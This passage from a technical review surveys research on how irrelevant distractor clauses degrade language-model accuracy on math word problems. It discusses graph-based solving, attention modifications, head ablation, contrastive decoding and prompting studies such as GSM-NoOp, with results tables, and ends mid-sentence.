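DAGGER changes the form of the solution so that a model has to select the numbers it will use before any calculation. Al Nazi and colleagues tested it on school arithmetic problems in Bangla, to which they added three kinds of distractor: quantities that belong to someone or something else, irrelevant properties of objects in the problem, and events with no effect, such as a purchase that someone plans and then cancels. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers stayed the same, which left 3,685 problems with distractors.

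The model writes a graph in which each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on other nodes. Each node is labelled as a distractor or not. For the problem about Lucy's bank balance, the graph could have nodes for 65, 15 and 4, a distractor node for her mother's rent of 10, a node that adds 65 and 15, and a final node that subtracts 4 from the sum. A program works backwards through the nodes that the final node depends on, and computes 76 without using the rent.

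The connections between the nodes are enough to keep the rent out of the calculation, but the labels also help. Al Nazi and colleagues trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, with and without the labels. On problems with added distractors from MSVAMP, one of the two source datasets, accuracy was 65.4 percent with labels and 60.4 percent without. On the original problems, the difference was only 0.6 points. Labelling each number apparently makes the model check whether it is relevant.

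The model first trained on 3,000 graphs written by GPT-4.1, all of which produced the right answer when executed. It then trained on 3,000 more problems with reinforcement learning. A graph received 0.5 for a valid format, 0.5 if the program could execute the graph, and 1 for the right answer. The reward did not depend on the distractor labels, and the researchers added no distractors to the training problems. GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 0.21 distractors per training problem, compared with 2.7 in the distracted test problems.

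The table gives accuracy in percent on the two Bangla datasets, with and without distractors, and the average number of tokens generated.

| Model and method | MGSM, clean | MGSM, distracted | MSVAMP, clean | MSVAMP, distracted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, chain of thought | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 | 599 |
| Gemma-3-12B, graph, no training | 60.4 | 47.7 | 74.2 | 61.1 | 316 |
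| Gemma-3-12B, graph, supervised | 70.0 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 334 |
| Gemma-3-12B, graph, supervised then reinforcement | 78.4 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 359 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 | 3,128 |

The fully trained model is about as accurate as Qwen3-8B on distracted MSVAMP problems but still much less accurate on MGSM. It uses about a ninth as many tokens overall. The comparison may slightly understate what long reasoning can do, because Qwen3-8B was limited to 7,168 tokens per answer.

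Most of the robustness seems to come from writing graphs rather than from the reward. On MSVAMP, distractors lowered accuracy by 23.6 points with a chain of thought but by only 13.1 points when the untrained model wrote graphs. The drop was 11.4 points after supervised training and 12.0 after reinforcement learning. Training improved accuracy on both clean and distracted problems but narrowed the gap between them only slightly. For the smaller Gemma-3-4B, reinforcement learning widened the gap from 22.7 to 27.4 points.

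Supervised training was also necessary, although it had produced poor results on NoisyBench. With reinforcement learning alone, Gemma-3-12B solved 48.4 percent of the distracted MGSM problems and 59.6 percent of the distracted MSVAMP ones, about the same as with no training. Al Nazi and colleagues explain that the model has to learn to write well-formed graphs before it can benefit from reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because training on 3,000 examples of a new format is less likely to overwrite existing skills than training on a broad set of answers to questions the model could already handle in its own way.

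GPT-4.1 also benefited from writing graphs, without any training. It solved 69.2 percent of the MGSM problems with distractors by writing graphs, compared with 64.9 percent with a chain of thought and 56.0 percent by writing programs. Programs and graphs both leave the arithmetic to a computer, so that can't explain why graphs did better than programs. The method suits problems that reduce to a few operations on known numbers, and Al Nazi and colleagues warn that it may not extend to geometry, algebra or proofs. Distractors about quantities belonging to someone or something else caused the most errors across all groups of models.

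## Changing attention and decoding

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's parameters but not the formula it uses to weigh its input. Some researchers think the formula itself is the problem, because it gives every token some weight, even irrelevant ones. They see better prompts and cleaner text as workarounds, and would instead change the attention calculation or the step that picks the next token. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from retrieval and word prediction rather than from reasoning problems with distractors.

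### Why no token gets zero weight

An attention head, one of the parallel calculations in a layer, computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point:

score = (query · key) ÷ √d

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The dot product (query · key) is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Softmax turns the scores into weights by dividing each exp(score) by the sum of all the exp(score) values. Before this step, engineers can also divide every score by a number called the temperature, which is normally 1. The head then uses the weights to average the values.

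Softmax attention gives every token some weight, because an exponential is never zero. When one token scores much higher than the rest, each of the others gets very little weight, but these small weights add up. If one useful token scores 5 and every irrelevant token scores 0, 148 irrelevant tokens together get about as much weight as the useful one.

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight of each irrelevant token | Their combined weight | Weight of the useful token |
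|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0063 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

To keep 90 percent of the weight, the useful token's score needs a lead of 6.8 over 100 irrelevant tokens and 9.1 over 1,000. *Sessa* (2026) proves more generally that, with n tokens in total, the combined weight of the others is at most (n − 1) × exp(−lead), so the useful token can keep its share if its lead grows with the logarithm of the text's length. But a model can't increase the lead forever. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

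Lowering the temperature has the same effect as increasing every lead, but the right temperature depends on the size of the input. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), the best temperature for tables of 8 cards failed on tables of 48 or more, and the best one for 32 cards failed on tables of 256 or more. Lowering the temperature as the number of competing pairs grew worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

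Another option is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses α-entmax, a family of functions that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. One member of the family subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 then become weights of 1, 0 and 0. With a learned temperature, the method worked on some synthetic tasks with inputs up to 1,000 times longer than those in training.

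### Too many tokens, or the wrong scores?

Exact zeros solve the problem of many small weights, but they don't help with a distractor that scores as high as the useful text. If we add a distractor that scores 2 to the example, the threshold method gives it and the useful token a weight of 0.5 each. If the distractor scores slightly higher than the useful token, sharper attention makes things worse, because at a temperature near zero the distractor gets nearly all the weight.

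*Attention at Absolute Zero* gives an example of this limit. Its networks were trained to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16 items. At zero temperature, they picked correctly from only 36.3 percent of sets of 4,096 items, because small errors in the learned scores put the wrong item first.

Each distractor in GSM-IC is a single sentence, so small attention weights adding up are unlikely to explain much of the harm. On-topic distractors also did more damage than off-topic ones, which fits the explanation that the model scores them too highly.

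Measuring attention can't show whether attention to distractors causes wrong answers, however, because the extra attention to distractors in those answers could be a result of the mistake. A better test is to change the attention and see whether the errors change. *Thought Anchors* (2025), for example, blocks all attention to one sentence in a model's reasoning and measures the effect on later sentences.

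*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) applied several such interventions to 15 models doing a memory task. Replacing the output of the ten most important heads with an average made the models worse at recognising targets in 42 of 43 comparisons, while doing the same to ten random heads had no effect. The models therefore needed the important heads, but sharpening the attention of the top three barely helped. In most cases where a model missed a target, its attention was already on the right item. Removing interference from other items helped more, but it required knowing the target in advance, so it was a test of the cause and not a usable remedy.

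### Subtracting one set of weights from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced an architecture in which each head computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other:

weights = softmax(first scores) − λ × softmax(second scores)

The model learns λ along with the queries and keys. The designers compare the method to noise-cancelling headphones. Suppose the first set of weights gives a useful token 0.4 and three irrelevant tokens 0.2 each, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.3 each. With λ at 0.5, the useful token gets 0.35 and each irrelevant one gets 0.05, so the useful token's share of the total rises from 40 to 70 percent. With λ at two thirds, the irrelevant tokens get zero. This works only if the second set of weights falls mainly on irrelevant text. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so the model has to learn it.

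The designers trained two models with 3 billion parameters in the same way, one with standard attention and one with differential attention. In one test, a text of 4,000 tokens contained sentences that each assigned a "magic number" to a city, and the model had to give the numbers for two cities. When the text contained only the two sentences it needed, the standard model scored 85 percent and the differential model 92 percent. When four more such sentences about other cities were added, the standard model's score fell 30 points to 55 percent, and the differential model's fell 7 points to 85 percent.

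The attention weights changed as intended. When the answer was at the end of the text, the standard model gave a weight of 0.09 to the answer and 0.49 to irrelevant text, while the differential model gave 0.40 to the answer and 0.01 to irrelevant text. The designers changed the attention formula and the error rate fell, which is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation in a finished model would be.

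However, the name of the city is enough to identify the right sentence in this task, whereas ignoring the mother's rent in the problem about Lucy's bank balance requires judging what the rent has to do with Lucy. The designers also tested mathematics, and after further training the differential model scored 11.3 points higher on average across eight benchmarks. These problems had no added distractors, so the gain may be a general improvement. The differential model was also less sensitive to the order of exemplars when classifying questions, but the designers did not test the order of premises.

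The differential design does not appear to hurt performance on inputs without distracting text. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the differential model averaged 56.2 percent and the standard model 55.4. However, its designers found that it processed 5 to 12 percent fewer tokens per second, and *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports significantly higher computation and peak memory use in practice. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft have since published a second version that generates text as fast as a standard model. It adds parameters for the second set of queries and uses fewer in other parts of the network.

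### Letting tokens mask earlier ones

In standard attention, a token can decide how much to read from earlier tokens, but it has no way to tell later tokens to ignore one of them. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, added this ability a year before their work on prompt repetition. Their method subtracts a penalty from each score before the softmax:

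weights = softmax(scores − penalties)

The penalty on a token is the sum of the amounts by which later tokens have masked it. One of the layer's existing heads supplies these amounts, so the method adds no parameters. Masking can only lower a score, and a token can't mask itself or the marker at the start of the text.

A simple test of the method is a list of assignments such as "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?", where the answer is the latest value of x, 3. The older assignment, x=1, is a close distractor. If both assignments to x score 4 and the other two score 0, each assignment to x gets a weight of 0.49. If x=3 masks x=1 with a penalty of 6, the weight of x=3 rises to 0.96.

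Leviathan and colleagues trained small models on lists of 128 assignments with three variables and 1,000 possible values. After 1,000 training steps, the model with selective attention was always right and the standard model was right 26 percent of the time. Both reached 100 percent by the end of training. But on out-of-distribution lists with only two possible values, where guessing would be right half the time, the standard model fell to 70 percent while the model with selective attention stayed at 100 percent.

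In ordinary language modelling, models with selective attention performed as well as standard models that had about twice as many attention heads. Selective attention also improved most results on six common benchmarks, usually by less than two points, so it doesn't appear to harm performance on clean inputs. In models trained to mask more, dropping heavily masked tokens from memory cut the memory needed for attention by a factor of 16 to 47, and word prediction was no worse than with standard attention.

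Selective attention looks well suited to word problems, because the question usually comes last and could mask irrelevant facts before the model answers. But Leviathan and colleagues did not test this, and they used the method only in models trained from scratch, most of them small by current standards. As with differential attention, only people who train a model can add it.

### Switching off heads that repeat the prompt

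Anyone who has a model's weights can change it without further training, for example by disabling some of its attention heads. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, looked for heads to disable after finding that models assign a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. They call this contextual entrainment. Putting "Japan is in Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" makes "Asia" more likely, and putting only the word "Asia" there has a similar effect. Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more likely after it appears in the prompt. The probability of such words is normally tiny but can rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

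False statements have a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raises the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raises the score of "Asia". Entrainment also occurs with random words, but this difference shows that it is more than mechanical copying.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for the settings that most increased the gap between the scores of the correct word and the distracting one, with a penalty to keep the number of heads small. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads. Turning these off lowered the distracting word's average rank among the model's predictions from 38th to 1,290th. Without any distracting context, its rank was 1,757th.

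But for capital cities, the correct word ranked first in every condition, even with the distracting context and all heads on, so switching off the heads changed the probabilities without correcting any errors. The set of 30 to 110 heads also differed by type of question, so a user would need to know the type in advance. Accuracy on other tasks, such as spelling correction, fell by up to about 3 points. Niu and colleagues do not propose the method as a remedy.

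Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, came closer to one. They ran a similar search for 16 types of factual question and kept the attention heads that the search switched off for at least half of the types. This gave each model a single set containing 2 to 4 percent of its heads, and switching that set off roughly halved entrainment. The table shows the effect on accuracy, in percent, when a true but irrelevant statement came before the question.

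| Model | No statement | With statement | With statement, heads off | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 61.5 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 84.8 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 82.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 88 |
| Average of six models | 77.5 | 60.7 | 64.5 | 23 |

Here, switching off the shared heads did raise accuracy on questions with the statement, by 3.8 points. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered average accuracy on those questions by 1.8 points, so the gain depended on which heads were switched off. On questions without the statement, switching off the shared heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 38 percent of questions had a distractor. Instruction-tuned models have a better trade-off, since they lost almost no accuracy on questions without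 the statement.

These are tests of factual recall, and it is unclear how much entrainment contributes to mistakes in reasoning. A wrong answer such as Lucy's $66 doesn't appear in the problem, so the model has to calculate it from the rent.

### Changing the heads that plan a calculation

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, intervened on models solving arithmetic problems with distractors. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed irrelevant clauses for problems based on GSM8K, and they chose plausible ones that left the answer unchanged. These distractors lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with a chain of thought from 95.0 to 78.0 percent. Neutral clauses with the same numbers as the distractors lowered it only to 89.8 percent, so most of the harm came from the operations the distractors suggested.

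To locate the failure, they took a problem that the model solved with the neutral clause but failed with the distracting one, and copied the model's internal vectors from the neutral version into the distracting version. Doing this at any of the first 22 of the 80 layers completely restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments suggest that the model plans which operations to use in the layers in between.

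Within those layers, Qu and Gomes looked at how each head's attention to the distracting clause affected the first word of the sentence where the model began using that clause. They found 134 heads that made this word less likely and 163 that made it more likely. They then switched the heads off on clean problems that the model had solved, and doubled the heads' output on problems with a distracting clause that the model had failed. The table gives the percentage of problems in each group that the model solved after these changes.

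| Heads changed | Clean problems, heads off | Distracted problems, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|
| The 134 that oppose using the clause | 47 | 51 |
| The 163 that favour using it | 6 | 33 |
| Both sets | 2 | 45 |
| Random heads from other layers | 98 | 19 |

To solve ordinary problems, the model needs the 163 heads that favour the distractor, so switching them off would badly hurt its performance. In one problem without a distractor, fog spreads 3 miles every 398 minutes across a city 42 miles wide, so it takes 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes to cover the city. With both sets of heads switched off, the model correctly worked out the time per mile but then answered 398.

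Doubling the 134 opposing heads is more promising, but the 51 percent figure overstates their role, because doubling random heads also fixed 19 percent of the failures. The model must have been so close to solving some of the failed problems that almost any change to it could fix them. Qu and Gomes also appear to have selected and tested the heads on largely the same failed problems, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

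The main gap is that Qu and Gomes doubled the heads only on problems the model had failed. If doubling kept every correct answer correct, accuracy on the distracted problems would rise from 78 to about 89 percent, recovering roughly two thirds of the loss. The gain would disappear if doubling made one in seven of the correct answers wrong. The effect on clean problems is also unknown. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, doubling similar heads beat doubling random ones by much less, 15 points at most. Qu and Gomes present the result as a guide to where a repair should act, not as a finished repair.

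### Steering attention towards marked text

Attention steering changes the attention weights within heads without turning the heads off. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced a method called PASTA, in which the user marks the important part of the prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a small number α, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Suppose a useful token and a distractor each have a weight of 0.44 and two neutral tokens have 0.06 each. If the user marks only the useful token and α is 0.01, its weight rises to about 0.99.

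*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares PASTA with SpotLight and InstABoost, which steer every attention head, so nobody has to choose the heads first. SpotLight guarantees the marked text a minimum share of the attention, and InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the marked text's attention scores. All three methods aim to make models follow instructions more closely. They could also strengthen an instruction to ignore irrelevant facts, but that is a guess.

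Steering is limited as a remedy for distractors because somebody must first decide which text matters, and a user who knows that could simply delete the rest. Unlike deletion, though, steering leaves the unmarked text available to the model with reduced attention, which helps if the marking is wrong.

Setting a distractor's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax blocks attention to it completely. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this for irrelevant images in a model that reads both images and text. One version stops only text tokens from attending to the distracting images, and another stops all other tokens. This difference matters because information from a distractor can spread through the tokens that attend to it, so blocking only the last step would be too late. The experiment counts both the wrong answers that blocking corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong,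 a comparison missing from Qu and Gomes's test.

Steering can lower accuracy on tasks that need more than retrieval. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) steered two Llama 2 models towards the user's text. This partly restored their ability to find a fact in a long document but lowered scores on DROP, whose questions often require combining several facts. Steering also requires access to the model's weights and custom attention code, which rules out several fast implementations that engineers normally use. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) steers more strongly when the model is uncertain and tests this on GSM8K and MATH-500, which are standard math benchmarks that don't test the effect of distractors.

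### Comparing predictions with and without the context

Contrastive decoding leaves attention alone and changes how the model picks the next token. The model makes two predictions, and a program favours tokens that score much higher in one than in the other. In context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), one prediction uses a retrieved passage and the other doesn't:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the passage − α × score without it

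Larger values of α make the passage count for more. This helps when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, but a distractor should count for less. Suppose that without a passage, a model gives "Europe" a score of 5 and "Asia" a score of 2 as the continent of Greece. With "Japan is in Asia" in the prompt, "Europe" stays at 5 and "Asia" rises to 4, so the model still answers correctly. At α = 0.9, a setting that *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses, "Europe" still scores 5 but "Asia" scores 1.9 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.8, so the model wrongly answers "Asia".

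Experiments with retrieval suggest the same conclusion. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that contrastive decoding with a fixed contrast strength beat most earlier decoding methods when the retrieved text was good, but performed significantly worse as retrieval quality fell.

Several variants try to avoid this. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) adds an irrelevant passage as a negative example, and the passage least similar to the relevant one gave the best results. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) is designed for retrieved passages that may be irrelevant. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) compares the model's predictions with and without the passage, and uses the one without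 it when the two agree and the model is confident. This protects answers from a passage that adds nothing, but a misleading passage can change the prediction as much as a useful one.

These methods take two to three times as long as normal decoding. They don't require changes to the network, but they need the model's scores for candidate tokens at every step, so only people who run the model themselves or have an interface that provides the scores can use them.

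There seem to be no tests of contrastive decoding on mathematics or logic problems with distractors. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) uses it to improve reasoning in general, applying it only at uncertain tokens to save computation. To use the method against a distractor, a program could favour the model's prediction from a filtered problem over its prediction from the original. For Lucy's bank balance, suppose the model gives $76 a score of 3 and $66 a score of 1 on the filtered problem, but scores of 2 and 2.5 on the original. With α at 0.9, the contrast widens the lead of $76 from 2 to 4.25. But $76 was already ahead on the filtered problem, so filtering alone would have given the same answer with one prediction per token instead of two.

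## Whether prompting gains hold on newer models and harder distractors

Shi and colleagues' instruction to ignore irrelevant information raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM-IC by 5.4 points, although the distractors stayed in the prompt. Later tests on other problems and models have been less encouraging.

Song and Tavanapong (2024), in *How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning*, tested the same instruction on 797 GSM-IC problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table compares their result with those of three other teams. It shows the percentage of problems containing distractors that each model solved using chain-of-thought prompting, first without and then with an instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

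| Tested by | Problems | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GSM-IC | code-davinci-002 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Song and Tavanapong | GSM-IC | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GSMIR | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.2 | 48.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | DI-GSM | GPT-4o | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | DI-GSM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6 | 84.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 3.9 points on GSM-IC but lost 1.8 on GSMIR, where the distractors stay close to the story. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different exemplars and possibly different versions of the model, but it suggests that the gain depends on the problems as well as the model.

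Some of the 3.9 points may also be general improvement. On the 100 base problems without distractors, the instruction raised accuracy from 88.5 to 91.0 percent, so the gap between clean and distracted problems shrank only from 4.6 points to 3.2. With least-to-most prompting, the gap went from 6.8 points to 6.5. (A change of 2.5 points on 100 problems could easily be chance, so the true split is uncertain.)

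### Harder distractors and a vaguer prompt

Song and Tavanapong also built a harder test. They took 300 problems from each of four collections of school problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each problem. In one problem, Claire makes a 3-egg omelet every morning, and the question is how many dozens of eggs she will eat in four weeks. The added sentence could be unrelated ("There are 15 TVs"), resemble a fact in the problem ("Scott makes a 23 egg omelet every morning"), or resemble the question ("Scott will eat 2 dozens of eggs in 4 weeks"). These three types of sentence lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by about 7, 15 and 22 points, respectively.

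The table gives its accuracy in percent with several prompting methods, averaged over the four collections.

| Method | Clean | Distracted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.7 | 72.3 | 14.4 |
| Least-to-most | 84.6 | 72.4 | 12.2 |
| Program | 84.3 | 60.1 | 24.2 |
| Progressive-hint | 86.8 | 69.6 | 17.2 |
| Noise Reduction | 84.5 | 82.6 | 1.9 |
| Noise Reduction Plus | 87.0 | 82.1 | 4.9 |

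Least-to-most prompting, the most robust style in Shi and colleagues' tests, was no more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting on the problems with distractors. Progressive-hint prompting, which gives the model its own earlier answers as hints, did worse than either. Voting over ten samples raised accuracy on these problems to 76.3 percent with chain-of-thought prompting and 80.0 percent with least-to-most prompting.

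In Song and Tavanapong's method, Noise Reduction, one call asks the model which sentences are irrelevant. A second call gives it the original problem with those sentences listed as noise, and tells it to remove them and solve the problem. To see how much the list mattered, they ran the second call with the list empty, leaving only the instruction "First remove Noise from Question and solve it step by step". Accuracy was 78.0 percent, which recovered about 40 percent of the loss, compared with 72 percent when the sentences were listed. The bare instruction beat chain of thought by 9 points on the easiest collection but by less than 3 on GSM8K, the hardest.

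Naming the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy on clean GSM8K problems to 70.3 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for a chain of thought, because the first call often flagged a sentence when none was irrelevant. In the Plus version, the model identifies the people and objects related to the question, and a short program then identifies the remaining sentences. This raised clean accuracy on GSM8K to 77.3 percent.

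### Eight exemplars on GSM-NoOp

The best-known evidence against prompting comes from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a further dataset, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but changes nothing. (In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.)

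In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
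| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

These prompts contained eight ordinary GSM8K exemplars, and Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried two other sets in their place. One set had eight versions of the same problem without the added clause, so a model could solve the new problem by repeating the exemplars' steps with different numbers. With this set, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between test sets for most of the stronger models they examined. The other set had eight different GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the added clauses. With this second set, Llama-3-8B stayed at about 19 percent and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

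GSM-Symbolic concludes that neither exemplars nor fine-tuning can easily fix the problem. The exemplar result is striking because Shi and colleagues had gained 4.4 points by including one irrelevant sentence in an exemplar. The claim about fine-tuning has much less support, because the model was fine-tuned on problems with one extra necessary clause and tested on problems with two, which tests difficulty rather than distraction. Training a model on distractors produced a large benefit in the GSM-DC experiments.

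The first replacement is also less informative than it looks. Its exemplars contain nothing to ignore, so they don't show a model what to do with a new clause, and the model could take the clause to be the one change it must account for. Some weaker models improved a lot with these exemplars, but they could have reached the right answer by copying the steps, so their success isn't evidence that they judged the clause irrelevant.

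The second replacement is closer to Shi and colleagues' test, and the outcomes may differ because their exemplar was more similar to the test problems. Its sentence about Liz's peaches closely resembles some of GSM-IC's template sentences. The clauses in GSM-NoOp concern things like fruit size, inflation and donations, and each is irrelevant for its own reason, so eight examples may not teach a model a rule that applies to a ninth. An exemplar with the same type of clause as the test problem would help to check this. None of the prompts included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

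### When the clause might matter

Another explanation for the poor results is that some of the added clauses are not plainly irrelevant. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the question asks how much he should pay now if prices were 10 percent lower last year. The model o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90, which is clearly wrong. But another problem asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini compared the food left after the donation and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, because the question makes the donation a condition.

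*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experiment used 945 new problems with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

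GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because Apple had tested the same version. Its drop almost disappeared although the model and prompt were the same, so the choice of clauses must account for most of the drop.

That doesn't prove the models were being reasonable on the other 828 problems. Other strong models can probably also dismiss the clauses that GPT-5.5 confidently labels irrelevant, so the audit may have removed hard distractors along with ambiguous ones. For example, it rejected a clause about last month's price, which is irrelevant if the question asks about today's. A kiwi's size is likewise irrelevant to a count of kiwis. A second auditor kept 36 percent of the problems instead of 12, though the drops on that larger set were also indistinguishable from zero. The 117 problems in the smaller set are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

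Qu and Gomes did the opposite, selecting clauses that were plausible enough to distract. They checked a random sample of the problems by hand to confirm that the answers were unchanged. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy still fell by 17 points, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least for that model. The harm from ordinary irrelevant remarks probably falls between the two studies' results.

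Ambiguity also makes a prompting gain harder to interpret. If a reader can't tell whether the donation matters, a sentence saying that the problem may contain irrelevant information helps clarify the question. The model would then improve because the task was clearer, even if it was no better at ignoring text. And if a clause is so plainly irrelevant that strong models lose only 0 to 2 points, an instruction can recover almost nothing.

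### A context window full of documents

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) tested much longer distractors. They put a GSM8K problem first, then filled up to 90 percent of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) with Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles. They ran this test on ten of their thirteen models because access limits ruled out the three Claude models.

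Accuracy fell by 56 points on average. GPT-4o lost 35 of 56 problems and Llama-3.1-405B lost 29, but o1-preview lost only two. Larger models did not always hold up better, since Gemma-2-27B fell by 84 points and Gemma-2-9B by 43.

Many of these failures differed from the kiwi error, in which models subtracted the small kiwis because they treated an irrelevant detail as relevant. In about 30 percent of cases the models gave no answer, often because they fell into endless repetition, and Llama-3.1-8B never answered. One model, asked how many apps Travis has on his tablet, wrote about an American military medal. Models with larger context windows also received more irrelevant text, so comparisons between models are unreliable.

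The prompt's wording may have worsened the results, because it introduced the documents with "Below is some context you may find useful to answering the question above", which is nearly the opposite of an instruction to ignore them. Chatziveroglou and colleagues didn't test the same documents with a neutral or cautionary introduction, so the effect of that sentence is unknown. They also ran each prompt only once in most cases.

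Short additions did much less harm. When the models themselves added harmless background to the problems, such as Claire being a fitness enthusiast, accuracy fell by 7 points on average, though GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. These additions rarely included a number or operation that could lead to a wrong calculation.

### Models that reason at length

The results for o1-preview suggest that training a model to reason at length can help, but not against every distractor. o1-preview handled a context window full of documents better than a single added clause in GSM-NoOp, which lowered its score by 15 points.

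Nor do reasoning models always do better than ordinary ones. In Islam and colleagues' test with rules about nonsense words, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules. Two models without such training, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B, stayed at 100 percent with 128. (Every correct answer was "True", so the fall is better evidence than the perfect scores.)

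No one seems to have published tests of Shi and colleagues' instruction on word problems with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. In the nearest results, a prompt for searching long texts lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on NoisyBench from 35.7 to 34.8 percent with random documents and from 34.8 to 32.6 percent with random chats. Telling models to focus on the essential part of the question also did little against the distractions that Huang and colleagues found by search.

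Lee and colleagues offer a possible reason. Distractors that resembled the question lengthened the models' reasoning, but making distractors longer did not, so the extra reasoning seems to be about text that looks useful. Asking such a model to check for relevance might make it reason even more about the distractor, though nobody has tested this.

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that prompting clearly helped models that reason about images. The prompt instructed the model to identify the main object first, then "Base your reasoning only on that object's own visual attributes." This raised accuracy for every model on two sets of images, and the models mentioned fewer features of the distracting objects or background in their reasoning. The prompt is more specific than "ignore irrelevant information" because it directs the model to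 the relevant information. The main object in a photograph is also usually easy to find, whereas the relevant facts in a word problem may not be.

With each of the hard retrieved passages that Amiraz and colleagues collected, models fail to follow the instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" more than 80 percent of the time. The same passages tend to mislead different models, so the kind of distractor seems to matter more here than the choice of model.

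### An experiment that could settle it

The existing studies change the model, the distractors, the exemplars and the instruction all at once. A better experiment would give several generations of models the same instruction and the same problems:

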